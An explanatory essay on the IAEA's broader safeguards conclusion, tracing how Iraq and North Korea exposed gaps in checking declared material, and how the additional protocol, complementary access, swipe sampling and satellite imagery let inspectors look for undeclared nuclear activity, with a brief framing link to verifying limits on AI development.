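# The IAEA's Broader Conclusion on Undeclared Nuclear Activity, and Whether AI Limits Could Be Eased on a Similar Finding

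## What nuclear safeguards check, and why declared material was not enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency), based in Vienna, checks whether States keep their nuclear material out of weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Each year the Agency's staff, the Secretariat, reports its conclusions to a 35-nation Board of Governors. For some States, the Secretariat reports that it found no sign of hidden nuclear material or work, and concludes that all the State's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The Agency calls this the broader conclusion because an older, narrower one covers only the material a State has reported. A State that receives the broader conclusion can expect lighter inspections, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also made it a trigger for lifting sanctions. An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would raise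 a similar problem, since its parties would want to know whether anyone was training AI systems at an unreported site.

For about two decades the Agency mostly checked the material that States showed it. Iraq and North Korea changed that in the early 1990s.

### The treaty and the safeguards agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in March 1970. Five of its members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon States because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, all other members undertake not to receive nuclear weapons from anyone, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. They also undertake to accept safeguards, so that other countries do not have to rely on their word alone.

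The treaty allows civil nuclear energy, and even affirms a right to it, which makes compliance hard to check. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. Inspectors therefore track the nuclear material, because looking for forbidden machines would not be enough.

A State without nuclear weapons meets its duty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency. *IAEA Safeguards* (Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues) gives a count of 176 such States in 2020. The agreements follow a model text, the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), under which the State accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", on its own soil or anywhere else under its control. Source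 material is, roughly, uranium and thorium in their ordinary forms. Special fissionable material is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which has a raised share of uranium-235, an isotope that splits easily. The full procedures do not apply to ore still in the mine, however. A State can also ask to exempt small amounts of material, and it can withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion.

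The model text also sets the aim of safeguards, which is to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Because of that last quoted phrase, the Agency does not have to show that missing plutonium went into a bomb. Under another clause, the Board can act merely because the Agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, and it did so in 1993.

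### How material accounting works

The State keeps the books and the Agency audits them. Soon after the agreement enters into force, the State sends an initial report that lists all the nuclear material it must place under safeguards. From this the Agency sets up an inventory, which later reports keep current. For accounting purposes the State and the Agency divide nuclear plants into material balance areas, zones small enough for the operator to measure whatever crosses the boundary. The State reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end. From time to time the operator also stops and measures everything actually present, and the State sends a balance:

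*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured*

Suppose a fuel plant opens the period with 400 kilograms of uranium, receives 250 and ships 240. The books should show 410. If the operator finds 407, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Powders stick to pipes and scales drift, so the books of a plant that handles loose material rarely balance exactly. The gap means little if the measurements have an uncertainty of 5 kilograms, but inspectors would have questions if the uncertainty were only half a kilogram. This is why the model agreement requires the Agency to give limits of accuracy along with each figure.

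Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis and check that the instruments are accurate. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras, so they do not have to remeasure everything at each visit. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last inspection, and a camera over a storage pond records whether anyone has moved the spent fuel. The IAEA's glossary lists tricks that such a system has to defeat: false shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

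The model agreement limits inspectors' access and the amount of inspection. On routine inspections, they may go only to the records and to "strategic points" that the State and the Agency fix in advance. A reactor may receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. The Agency normally gives notice of at least 24 hours for the plants with the most sensitive material and a week for the rest, although it may make some visits unannounced. It may also carry out special inspections, at other places or beyond the routine effort, if it finds the State's information inadequate, but it must consult the State and obtain its agreement to the extra access. If the State refuses, the matter goes to the Board.

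The Agency judges how much missing material would matter by using the significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses in processing.

| Material | One significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 months if still in spent fuel |
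| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 months if still in spent fuel |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The two columns together shape the inspection schedule. The faster a State could turn a stock into a weapon, the more often inspectors need to check it. In 2018 the Agency had more than 212,000 significant quantities under safeguards and carried out 2,195 inspections, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019).

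People often mistake the significant quantity for the least amount that would make a bomb, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the Agency's. If the Agency adopted 4 kilograms, Moore estimates, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so the choice of number is political and budgetary as well as technical. If 4 or 5 kilograms are enough for a weapon, a State could divert that much and stay under the threshold that inspectors plan around.

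### All material in law, declared material in practice

The balance equation can reveal a loss from recorded stocks, but no choice of threshold would let it detect uranium that was never recorded.

Under the model agreement, this gap should not have existed. The agreement gives the Agency "the right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material it covers, and that includes material a State leaves out of its report. Yet Hibbs and colleagues write that before 1991, inspectors concentrated on the material and plants that States had declared. They stress that this was a matter of practice, not law, and that the Agency's member States later confirmed this.

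The model text makes the habit easy to understand. Its opening part covers all nuclear material everywhere. The procedural part, which sets out what inspectors may do on a given day, deals mostly with strategic points, notice periods and limits on inspection effort, and requires the Agency to ask only for the information it needs. In a 1989 paper, the IAEA summed up the approach as "verification of nuclear material at certain strategic points", while also noting that States accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

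The yearly conclusions had the same limit. In the early years the Secretariat generally reported that none of the material "placed under" safeguards had been diverted, or that it had accounted for all of it. Either statement could be true even if the State had a second, undeclared stock elsewhere. The Secretariat judged its work by four technical measures: the significant quantity, the time available for detection, the chance of detecting a diversion, and the chance of a false alarm. In January 1991 it began using more detailed inspection criteria, a few months before events in Iraq showed that such criteria could miss undeclared nuclear activity.

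### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had ratified the treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972. Inspectors knew its main nuclear site, the research centre at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. In the Gulf War cease-fire resolution of 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered the Agency to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities on site. A separate UN commission could add any site it chose to the inspections.

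The chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) shows a series of partial admissions by Iraq. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare under the resolution. The Agency asked for clarification, and nine days later Iraq produced a list of materials and facilities. The first inspection team arrived in May to check that list. A second arrived in late June and made short-notice visits to several further sites. At two of them, Abu Ghraib and Falluja, the Iraqi authorities kept the inspectors out and removed material against the chief inspector's orders. The inspectors concluded from photographs and other evidence that Iraq was secretly enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones follow a tighter curve and land apart from the rest.

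On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large clandestine enrichment programme. Iraq had worked mostly on the electromagnetic method and had also explored three others. Eleven days later the Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any member State.

The scale surprised the inspectors. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the value of the equipment and labour at perhaps 5 to 10 billion dollars over ten years, with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judged that the electromagnetic plant had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb. According to later Agency findings republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq at first tried to hide the entire programme by removing equipment from the sites, and it kept concealing parts of its centrifuge and weapon design work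 even after its July admission.

Hibbs and colleagues are mostly right when they write that these discoveries raised questions only about the completeness of declarations, and not about how the Agency had safeguarded declared material and plants. In Iraq, though, some of the hidden work went on in buildings that inspectors already visited. In August 1991 the Director General reported to the Board that Iraq had also secretly produced and separated plutonium inside safeguarded facilities. Iraqi staff had planned to make several kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiate it in a research reactor and extract the plutonium.

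It is also hard to credit ordinary safeguards with the discovery. The inspectors who uncovered the programme used powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, which were far stronger than those the Agency had under a normal agreement. According to the IAEA's record, when the Board discussed the case that year, one governor congratulated the staff on showing that the Agency could deal with undeclared activity "given the appropriate tools".

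### The Agency admits the gap

The IAEA's *Annual Report for 1991* (1992) includes the Safeguards Statement, the Secretariat's public summary of its conclusions. The Secretariat still considered it reasonable to conclude that the material under safeguards had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for. But in the same passage it reported that Iraq had failed to declare nuclear activities and material. It also acknowledged that, because of limits in the Agency's information and existing practices, violations "could occur without detection by the Agency, particularly at non-declared facilities".

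In February 1992, as Hibbs and colleagues recount, the Board confirmed its understanding that the Agency must give assurances about both the correctness and the completeness of States' declarations. A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it lists everything the State had to report. A State can fully meet the first standard and fail the second, and Iraq had come close to doing so. The Board created no new duty, since the agreements already covered all material, but after its confirmation the Secretariat could hardly deny that it was responsible for looking for undeclared material. The Board also reaffirmed the right to make special inspections.

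### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. It submitted its initial report on 4 May, and inspections began the same month. By then, inspectors were checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium. It said its staff had extracted this in a single run in 1990, from a small reactor's spent fuel, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The inspectors tested this account by sampling the plutonium and the leftover waste. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel sat in the reactor, and plutonium and waste from the same run should match. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes mismatches found from July 1992 onward. The plutonium did not fit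 the history North Korea had given for the fuel, and neither the plutonium nor the waste fitted a single run. The Agency could not rule out that North Korea held more plutonium than it had declared, and could not tell whether the excess came to "grams or kilograms", a very wide range when a significant quantity is 8 kilograms.

Sampling more nuclear waste would have helped the Agency determine how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The United States gave the Agency satellite images of two structures missing from North Korea's initial report, both of a type usually used to store nuclear waste. An account on a United Nations website says the North Koreans had disguised them with trees and other camouflage. In September 1992 Agency officials briefly visited a building under military control. They saw only one storey, but later information suggested there was another below ground. North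 Korea refused to let them return to take samples, arguing that the sites were military and that the Agency had relied on information from a third party.

On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, invoked the clause on special inspections. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement. It also found that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted.

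The two cases exposed different weaknesses. In Iraq, the Agency lacked the information to know where to look. In North Korea, laboratory analysis under an ordinary agreement showed that the declaration was inconsistent with the results, and foreign intelligence then suggested where the missing evidence might be. The Agency had the right to ask for access but could not force the State to grant it. It never established how much plutonium, if any, the first declaration had left out.

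### Programme 93+2 and the additional protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and planned two-year length, to improve its ability to check whether States' declarations were complete. The IAEA divides the resulting measures into two parts. It could adopt the first part at once under its existing agreements, but the second required new legal authority that only the States could grant.

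The second part led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A State that accepts a protocol based on this model gives the Agency more information and lets inspectors into more places than its safeguards agreement provides for. According to the Agency, the safeguards agreement already gave it authority to verify all the nuclear material in a State but only limited tools for doing so, and the protocol adds more.

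The protocol is a separate agreement, so each State had to decide whether to accept it. Hibbs and colleagues counted 145 States that had signed a protocol or brought one into force by August 2020, almost four-fifths of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons. In the rest, the Agency still had to look for undeclared material with much the same legal powers as before 1991.

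## What the broader conclusion says and what it does not

Once a State has accepted an additional protocol, inspectors can look for things it has not declared. The Secretariat reports the result in a short formula that changes little from year to year. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the formula covers 74 States and consists of three findings and a conclusion.

### The findings and the conclusion

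The Secretariat reported that in these States it had found:

- "no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material" out of peaceful use;
- no indication that anyone had secretly produced or processed nuclear material at a declared site;
- "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities".

"On this basis", it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

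Each finding corresponds to a way of cheating. A State could take plutonium from a stock that inspectors already count. It could do undeclared work in a declared plant, as Iraq did when its staff made plutonium inside safeguarded buildings. Or it could build a separate secret plant, as Iraq did for its electromagnetic enrichment. In its statement for 2018, the IAEA listed only diversion and undeclared material or activities. It added the finding about declared sites later. The addition makes the formula more explicit but probably no stricter, since secret work at a declared plant was already an undeclared activity.

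The conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" is a claim about the State, inferred from findings of "no indication", which describe the evidence that the Secretariat had. This inference is reliable only to the extent that the Agency was likely to notice a violation.

Deciding what counts as an indication also takes some judgement. The Secretariat can draw the conclusion once it has finished evaluating the State and has found nothing that "in its judgement, would give rise to a safeguards concern". It must address every anomaly and inconsistency it finds, but an odd measurement with an innocent explanation need not prevent it from drawing the conclusion.

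The yearly conclusion is also separate from the result of the accounting. Hibbs and colleagues point out that the model agreement provides for separate technical conclusions, which the Agency sends to the State concerned. Those contain the figures for material unaccounted for. The public conclusion contains no number or margin of error.

### The weaker conclusions

The IAEA uses other standard wordings for other States, which its online guide *Drawing safeguards conclusions* lists by type of agreement.

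The full Safeguards Implementation Report has restricted distribution, and the Board decides each year whether to release the Safeguards Statement. On 9 June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, asked for the release of the statement for 2025 (*Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026), and the Agency published it that month. The figures below come from a Japanese-language summary by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026).

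| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still open | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
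| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only (Iran) | 1 | As above, but only for plants that the military attacks of June 2025 did not affect |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement with an old small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Voluntary-offer agreement (the five nuclear-weapon States) | 5 | Safeguarded material in selected plants stayed in peaceful use, or the State withdrew it as its agreement allows |
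| Item-specific agreement (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Safeguarded material, plants and other items stayed in peaceful use |

Three more members of the non-proliferation treaty had no safeguards agreement in force, so the Secretariat could draw no conclusion about them. There were 11 such States in 2018. The table also leaves out North Korea, where the Agency has been unable to carry out any checks since April 2009.

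The Secretariat's conclusion covers undeclared nuclear material only if it refers to "all" nuclear material rather than "declared" nuclear material. For 2018, for example, the IAEA concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. In the same report it repeated its assessment that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared but had not. The two statements are consistent because the conclusion covered only what Syria had reported. Conclusions before 1991 were limited in the same way, but the Secretariat now draws attention to the limit.

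A State with both agreements receives the narrower wording when the Secretariat has not finished looking for undeclared material. A State without an additional protocol receives the same wording because the IAEA does not think its tools there are good enough to rule out undeclared material and activities. The Agency still looks for signs of undeclared work in such a State, using satellite images and environmental samples among other things, and would have to report any it found. But without the protocol's measures, the IAEA writes, it cannot give "credible assurance" that the State as a whole has no undeclared material or activities.

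The conclusions for the nuclear-armed States are narrower still. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the non-proliferation treaty, and the Secretariat reports only on the material, plants and equipment named in their agreements. Each of the five nuclear-weapon States has a voluntary-offer agreement, under which it gives the Agency a list of eligible plants. The Agency picks some of them to inspect, partly for practical reasons such as gaining experience with new inspection methods. The conclusion for 2024 covered ten plants across all five countries, according to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA).

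These five States may also withdraw material from safeguards, and the formula for them allows for that. The broader conclusion has no such allowance, which could become awkward. Australia, which has the broader conclusion, is consulting the Agency about arrangements for nuclear-powered submarines. Its safeguards agreement permits this military use, but fuel in a warship is hard to describe as being in a "peaceful activity". The Secretariat will presumably need new wording for the first State that uses nuclear material this way.

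### Who can receive it

The Agency draws the broader conclusion only for a State that has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. The five nuclear-weapon States and India have additional protocols but no comprehensive agreements. Israel and Pakistan have no comprehensive agreements either. The Agency therefore cannot draw the conclusion for these eight States under their present agreements, however fully they cooperate. The conclusion would in any case be false of any State with a nuclear arsenal, since some of that State's nuclear material is in warheads.

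For 2018 the Agency also counted protocols that States were applying provisionally, before entry into force. This made Iran one of the eligible States for that year, although its evaluation was still open.

The Agency applies the requirement literally, as its footnotes on three countries with overseas territories show. Denmark's conclusion covers the Faroe Islands, and it covers Greenland only because Denmark has a separate safeguards agreement and protocol for it. The conclusion for the Kingdom of the Netherlands covers only its European part, because Aruba, Curaçao, Sint Maarten, Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba fall under a different safeguards agreement, to which the Kingdom has not added a protocol. New Zealand's conclusion leaves out the Cook Islands and Niue, which its safeguards agreement covers but its protocol does not.

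The Agency excludes Niue from the broader conclusion because it has no additional protocol there, not because anyone seriously expects a bomb programme on the island. The conclusion covers only places where both the safeguards agreement and the additional protocol apply. For 2018, the Agency instead drew the conclusion about declared material for Niue and the other excluded territories. It also draws the broader conclusion for Taiwan, which it does not include in its count of States.

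### Small quantities protocols

A small quantities protocol reduces what a State has to do, which is nearly the opposite of what an additional protocol does, despite the similar name. Many States have so little nuclear material, if any, that the full accounting procedures would serve little purpose. A 1974 standard text let such States suspend most of these procedures. Unfortunately, those suspended included the State's duty to send the Agency an initial report on all its nuclear material and the Agency's right to check on site.

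In 2005 the Board decided that the old text was a weakness in the system and approved a new one. Under the new text, the State must send the initial report, and the Agency can again carry out inspections, including special inspections. A State that has or plans a nuclear plant cannot use the protocol. The change took effect for each State only after it agreed in an exchange of letters with the Director General, and at the end of 2018, 35 States still had the old text in operation.

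The Agency still drew conclusions for these States until its statement for 2023, in which the Secretariat gave notice that it would stop. Reporting that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" meant very little where the State had never had to declare its material and inspectors could not visit. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) repeats the reasons for stopping: the Agency had no report from these States, it had no right to verify, and the States had had a long time since 2005 to change the text.

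The statement for 2024 was the first to withhold conclusions for this reason, and it did so for 15 States. According to JAEA, 14 of them had no additional protocol and one did. Of the 137 States with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, 75 received the broader conclusion and 61 had evaluations still open. The remaining State was the one among the 15 that had a protocol.

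The number of States without a conclusion for this reason fell to 11 for 2025. Six States amended or cancelled their old protocols in the year to June 2025. One of them, Saudi Arabia, cancelled its protocol and so came under the full procedures. Losing a conclusion may have pushed some of them to act, though the Agency had been asking them to for almost twenty years.

### From two States to 75

The Secretariat first drew the broader conclusion in its report for 1999, issued in May 2000. Hibbs and colleagues quote the passage, in which the Secretariat reported that it had evaluated all the information it had on two States, including what it had gathered under their additional protocols, and had found no indication of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. The Secretariat also first used the term "broader conclusion" in that report, meaning a conclusion "about the absence of undeclared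 nuclear material and activities". Today's wording is more careful, since the conclusion itself no longer mentions absence.

Before the report for 2003, the Secretariat made one general statement about safeguarded material in all States. Since that report, it has grouped its conclusions by type of agreement, so readers can tell which States were eligible for the stronger wording but did not get it.

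| Year covered | States with both agreements | Broader conclusion | Evaluation still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 127 | 70 | 57 |
| 2018 | 129 | 70 | 59 |
| 2022 | 134 | 74 | 60 |
| 2023 | 136 | 74 | 62 |
| 2024 | 137 | 75 | 61 |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 | 63 |

About 55 per cent of eligible States had the broader conclusion in 2017, and the share was almost the same in 2025. New States bring additional protocols into force about as fast as the Agency reaches the conclusion for States that already had them.

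A State can wait years for the broader conclusion. Of the 59 States whose evaluations were open for 2018, 52 were still waiting five years later. Six had received the conclusion: El Salvador, Lesotho, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Paraguay and the United Arab Emirates. The other State, Iran, was no longer in the group because it had stopped applying its protocol. Morocco, one of the 52, first received the conclusion for 2024.

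### Common misreadings

The Secretariat draws the broader conclusion again every year, for the year just ended, so a State that has received it once does not keep it automatically. Japan has received it for every year since 2003, and its regulator still reports each renewal. The United Arab Emirates recently announced its fourth, as Rasheed reported in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*. The Agency usually renews the conclusion, but it can decline to. Libya and Ukraine both had it for 2018 but not for 2023.

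Governments that receive the broader conclusion sometimes describe it in stronger terms than the Agency does. Yabiladi's *Morocco achieves top IAEA assurance for peaceful nuclear use* relays a press release in which Morocco's regulator described the result as "confirming the absence of undeclared nuclear activities". The Agency said it had seen no indication of any. The Agency's own report for 1999 also used the word "absence", and it still writes of "increased assurance of the absence" of undeclared activity when it explains why lighter inspections are acceptable. Even so, "confirming" suggests that no doubt is left, which is a stronger claim than increased assurance.

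The conclusion covers where nuclear material was during a past year, not what a government wants. A State could satisfy every part of the formula while its leaders privately hoped to keep the option of a weapon open, provided they had not acted on that hope in a way the agreements required them to declare. For States that already have the conclusion, the IAEA still works out how each could obtain material for a weapon and how long that would take, with two years or less counting as "near term". It then plans more checks on the shorter routes.

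Lacking the conclusion is not in itself a reason to suspect a State. The 62 States with open evaluations for 2023 included Iraq, but also Fiji, Costa Rica, Mexico and the Marshall Islands. Ukraine again did not receive the conclusion for 2025 because, as the EU (2026) told the Board, conditions beyond Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The Agency had found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern. When the Secretariat has a specific concern about a State, it names the State and describes the concern separately, as it has done for years with the destroyed building in Syria.

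## The information and access an additional protocol gives inspectors

Under an additional protocol, a State must report on its nuclear material and on the buildings, equipment and research that surround it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the 1997 model text, which has 18 articles and two annexes. If a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement concludes a protocol, it must accept every measure in the model.

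### What the State must declare

The State sends most of its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and updates it by 15 May each year. Much of the declaration concerns places that may hold no nuclear material.

The State must describe any research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, and say where it takes place, if the government funds, specifically authorises or controls it. The fuel cycle covers reactors and the industrial steps around them, such as enriching uranium, making fuel and reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. Spinning empty centrifuges at a government laboratory to test their bearings would count, but basic physics and work on medical isotopes would not. The State need only "make every reasonable effort" to report private research without government involvement, and only if that research specifically concerns enrichment,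 reprocessing or the processing of certain wastes.

The State must supply a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including canteens as well as reactor halls. The description must cover a building's contents if these are not obvious from its use. The State draws the site boundary itself, so it could leave out a building it would rather not describe. To guard against this, the Agency can ask what goes on at a location outside the boundary that it thinks may serve the work on the site.

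Under the protocol, the State also reports the location, status and capacity of each uranium mine and ore-concentration plant, and the country's total output. It must also report uranium that is still too impure for fuel or enrichment, wherever one location holds more than ten tonnes. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235, which is close to one significant quantity. The State does not have to keep the detailed accounts required for purer material, so the Agency can roughly estimate the supply from these reports but cannot audit a material balance.

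The annex on factories, *List of Activities Referred to in Article 2.a.(iv) of the Protocol* (1998), begins with the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside an enrichment centrifuge. It also includes electromagnetic isotope separators, which Iraq had built in secret, as well as nuclear-grade graphite, heavy water and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The State reports the scale of operations at each location that does such work.

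Every three months the State reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment and materials, including where the buyer intends to use them. If the Agency asks the importing State to confirm a delivery, that State has 60 days to answer. The reporting State also describes its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, so a large new plant that was never in those plans would raise questions.

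The declaration is useful even though a government with a secret programme will leave it out, because the government has many more statements to keep consistent with each other and with what outsiders can see. The protocol also widens what counts as a violation. Under the safeguards agreement alone, a State could make centrifuges without reporting the factory as long as no nuclear material was involved. Under the protocol, not reporting the factory is a breach, and the Agency may find it before any uranium arrives.

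### Complementary access

The Agency can follow up a declaration with a visit, which it calls complementary access. These visits cannot be routine audits, because the model text forbids the Agency to check the declared information "mechanistically or systematically". The Agency needs a reason for each visit, and the reason required depends on the type of place.

| Place | Permitted reason | What inspectors may do | If the State cannot give access |
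|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | A selective check that nothing is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | The text offers no alternative |
| Mines, concentration plants, and declared stocks of impure uranium, exempted material or certain wastes | The same | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, read records about the material | The text offers no alternative |
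| Decommissioned plants | To confirm that the plant is out of use | As on a nuclear site | The text offers no alternative |
| Declared research locations and factories off the site, and importers of listed equipment | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the State's information | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means |
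| Any other place the Agency names | The same | Take environmental samples, and do more only if the results leave the question open | It must make every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

The Agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice of access, stating its reasons and planned activities. When inspectors are at a nuclear site, or going there, for an inspection or to check a plant's design, the Agency can ask to see another place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. An operator might be able to hide some papers in two hours, but probably couldn't dismantle and remove a hall of centrifuges.

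When a visit concerns a question or inconsistency, the State first gets a chance to explain, unless the Agency thinks the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. Visits take place in working hours unless the State agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

Some of the protocol's administrative clauses are also important for access. The older model agreement required the State to accept each proposed inspector before the Agency could send that person. Under the protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the State objects within three months. The State must also issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. Without such a visa, an inspector could wait several weeks to enter the country, which would defeat the purpose of a 24-hour notice period.

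The State can ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see, to keep knowledge useful for making weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. For example, an operator might cover part of a machine or lead the inspectors along a fixed route. The arrangement must still let inspectors do what they need to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared material or activities. The State and the Agency have to work out the details together, and the article does not provide a way to settle a disagreement about how much the operator may cover.

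### Why this is not inspection anywhere at any time

The inspectors whom the Security Council sent to Iraq in 1991 came much closer to having the right to go anywhere at any time than inspectors do under an additional protocol. Under a protocol, the Agency can name any location in the country, including military bases. But to visit a place with no declared nuclear connection, it must have an unresolved question about the information the State has provided. It gives a day's notice, and at first may only collect samples. If the State says it cannot let the inspectors in, it can offer them access to an adjacent location instead.

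The protocol also does little to reveal weapons work outside the fuel cycle. A State does not have to declare research on designing a bomb's explosive parts or detonators. Inspectors can read records of nuclear material, production or shipping at certain places, but the protocol gives them no general right to question scientists or search design files.

On paper, the special inspection in the older safeguards agreement is in some ways a stronger tool than access under an additional protocol. The Agency can use it to seek more information as well as access to more locations, and need not begin with environmental samples. However, the Agency still needs the State's agreement, and requesting a special inspection makes it public that the State's explanations have failed, so the Agency has hardly ever requested one. Romania's new government invited a special inspection in 1992 to examine work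 done under the previous regime, and North Korea refused one the next year. The Agency did not demand one in Syria, although Syria allowed only a single visit to the site of the destroyed building at Dair Alzour.

Complementary access carries less stigma than a special inspection. The Agency can ask to see a building on a nuclear site even if it suspects nothing, and a State that accepts such visits every year has less reason to treat the next one as an accusation. Special inspections remain important in countries without a protocol, where the Agency has no other way to insist on seeing an undeclared place.

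### What a swipe can reveal

Processing uranium or plutonium spreads particles of it, even in a well-run plant. Many of the particles are only about a thousandth of a millimetre across. They settle on floors, ledges and ventilation ducts, and are very hard to clean away completely. Inspectors wipe such surfaces with small cotton cloths and seal the cloths in bags for analysis.

At the laboratory, analysts look for particles that contain uranium and measure the mix of isotopes in individual particles with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. A higher share shows that someone has enriched the material, and roughly how far.

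Laboratories can measure the particles in a swipe sample one by one, which matters because an average can hide a small amount of highly enriched uranium. Suppose a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 4 per cent, and a swipe picks up 1,000 particles of equal size, 999 at 4 per cent and one at 60 per cent. If the laboratory dissolved the whole sample and measured the average, it would get about 4.06 per cent, which would seem consistent with the declaration. Measuring each particle would reveal the one at 60 per cent, which does not fit the declaration and which the State would have to explain.

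The particles may have an innocent explanation. Second-hand equipment can bring them from another country, and people can carry them on their clothes. Inspectors can also seldom tell from a particle alone when the material was processed or how much there was. A single finding therefore usually leads to further inquiry, as it did in Iran after the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations it visited under complementary access in 2019 and 2020.

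A swipe that finds no nuclear material is weaker evidence than one that does, because workers may have handled only sealed items, or someone may have stripped the room before the inspectors came. Swipes also cannot detect a workshop that makes centrifuge parts but has never held uranium, which is one reason the protocol includes visual checks and production records.

The Agency takes environmental samples in countries without an additional protocol, but a protocol lets it take them in more places. The protocol also provides for sampling across a wide area to look for a hidden plant whose location the Agency doesn't know, but the Agency cannot ask for this until the Board has approved the method and procedures.

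### Satellite images and trade records

The value and the limits of satellite images are clearest in North Korea, where the Agency has had no inspectors since 2009. In its report for 2018, the IAEA described signs that a reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear site had run until mid-August, then on and off through November, and not at all in December. The steam plant that served the Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea separates plutonium, ran in the spring, but the Agency judged that the run was too short to reprocess a complete reactor core. Satellites could provide this much detail because reactors and steam plants give off heat.

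The Agency was much less sure about a group of buildings near Pyongyang. It wrote only that the size of the main building and the infrastructure around it were "not inconsistent with a centrifuge enrichment facility". Centrifuges give off little heat and fit inside an ordinary-looking hall. The Agency added that it could not confirm what any of these places were for without access.

In a State with a protocol, analysts can compare the same kind of image with the State's own site map. If the image shows a new building that is not on the map, the Agency can ask about it and then visit to check what the building contains.

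Trade records can give the Agency a similar lead. If one State reports exporting reactor-grade zirconium tubes and the buyer's government has declared no use for them, the discrepancy needs explaining. The Agency can ask the importing State to confirm the delivery and, if the answer does not resolve the discrepancy, ask to visit the place where the goods went. Export reports from the five nuclear-weapon States are also useful. The IAEA says it applies protocols in those States partly to obtain information that strengthens its conclusions about other countries.

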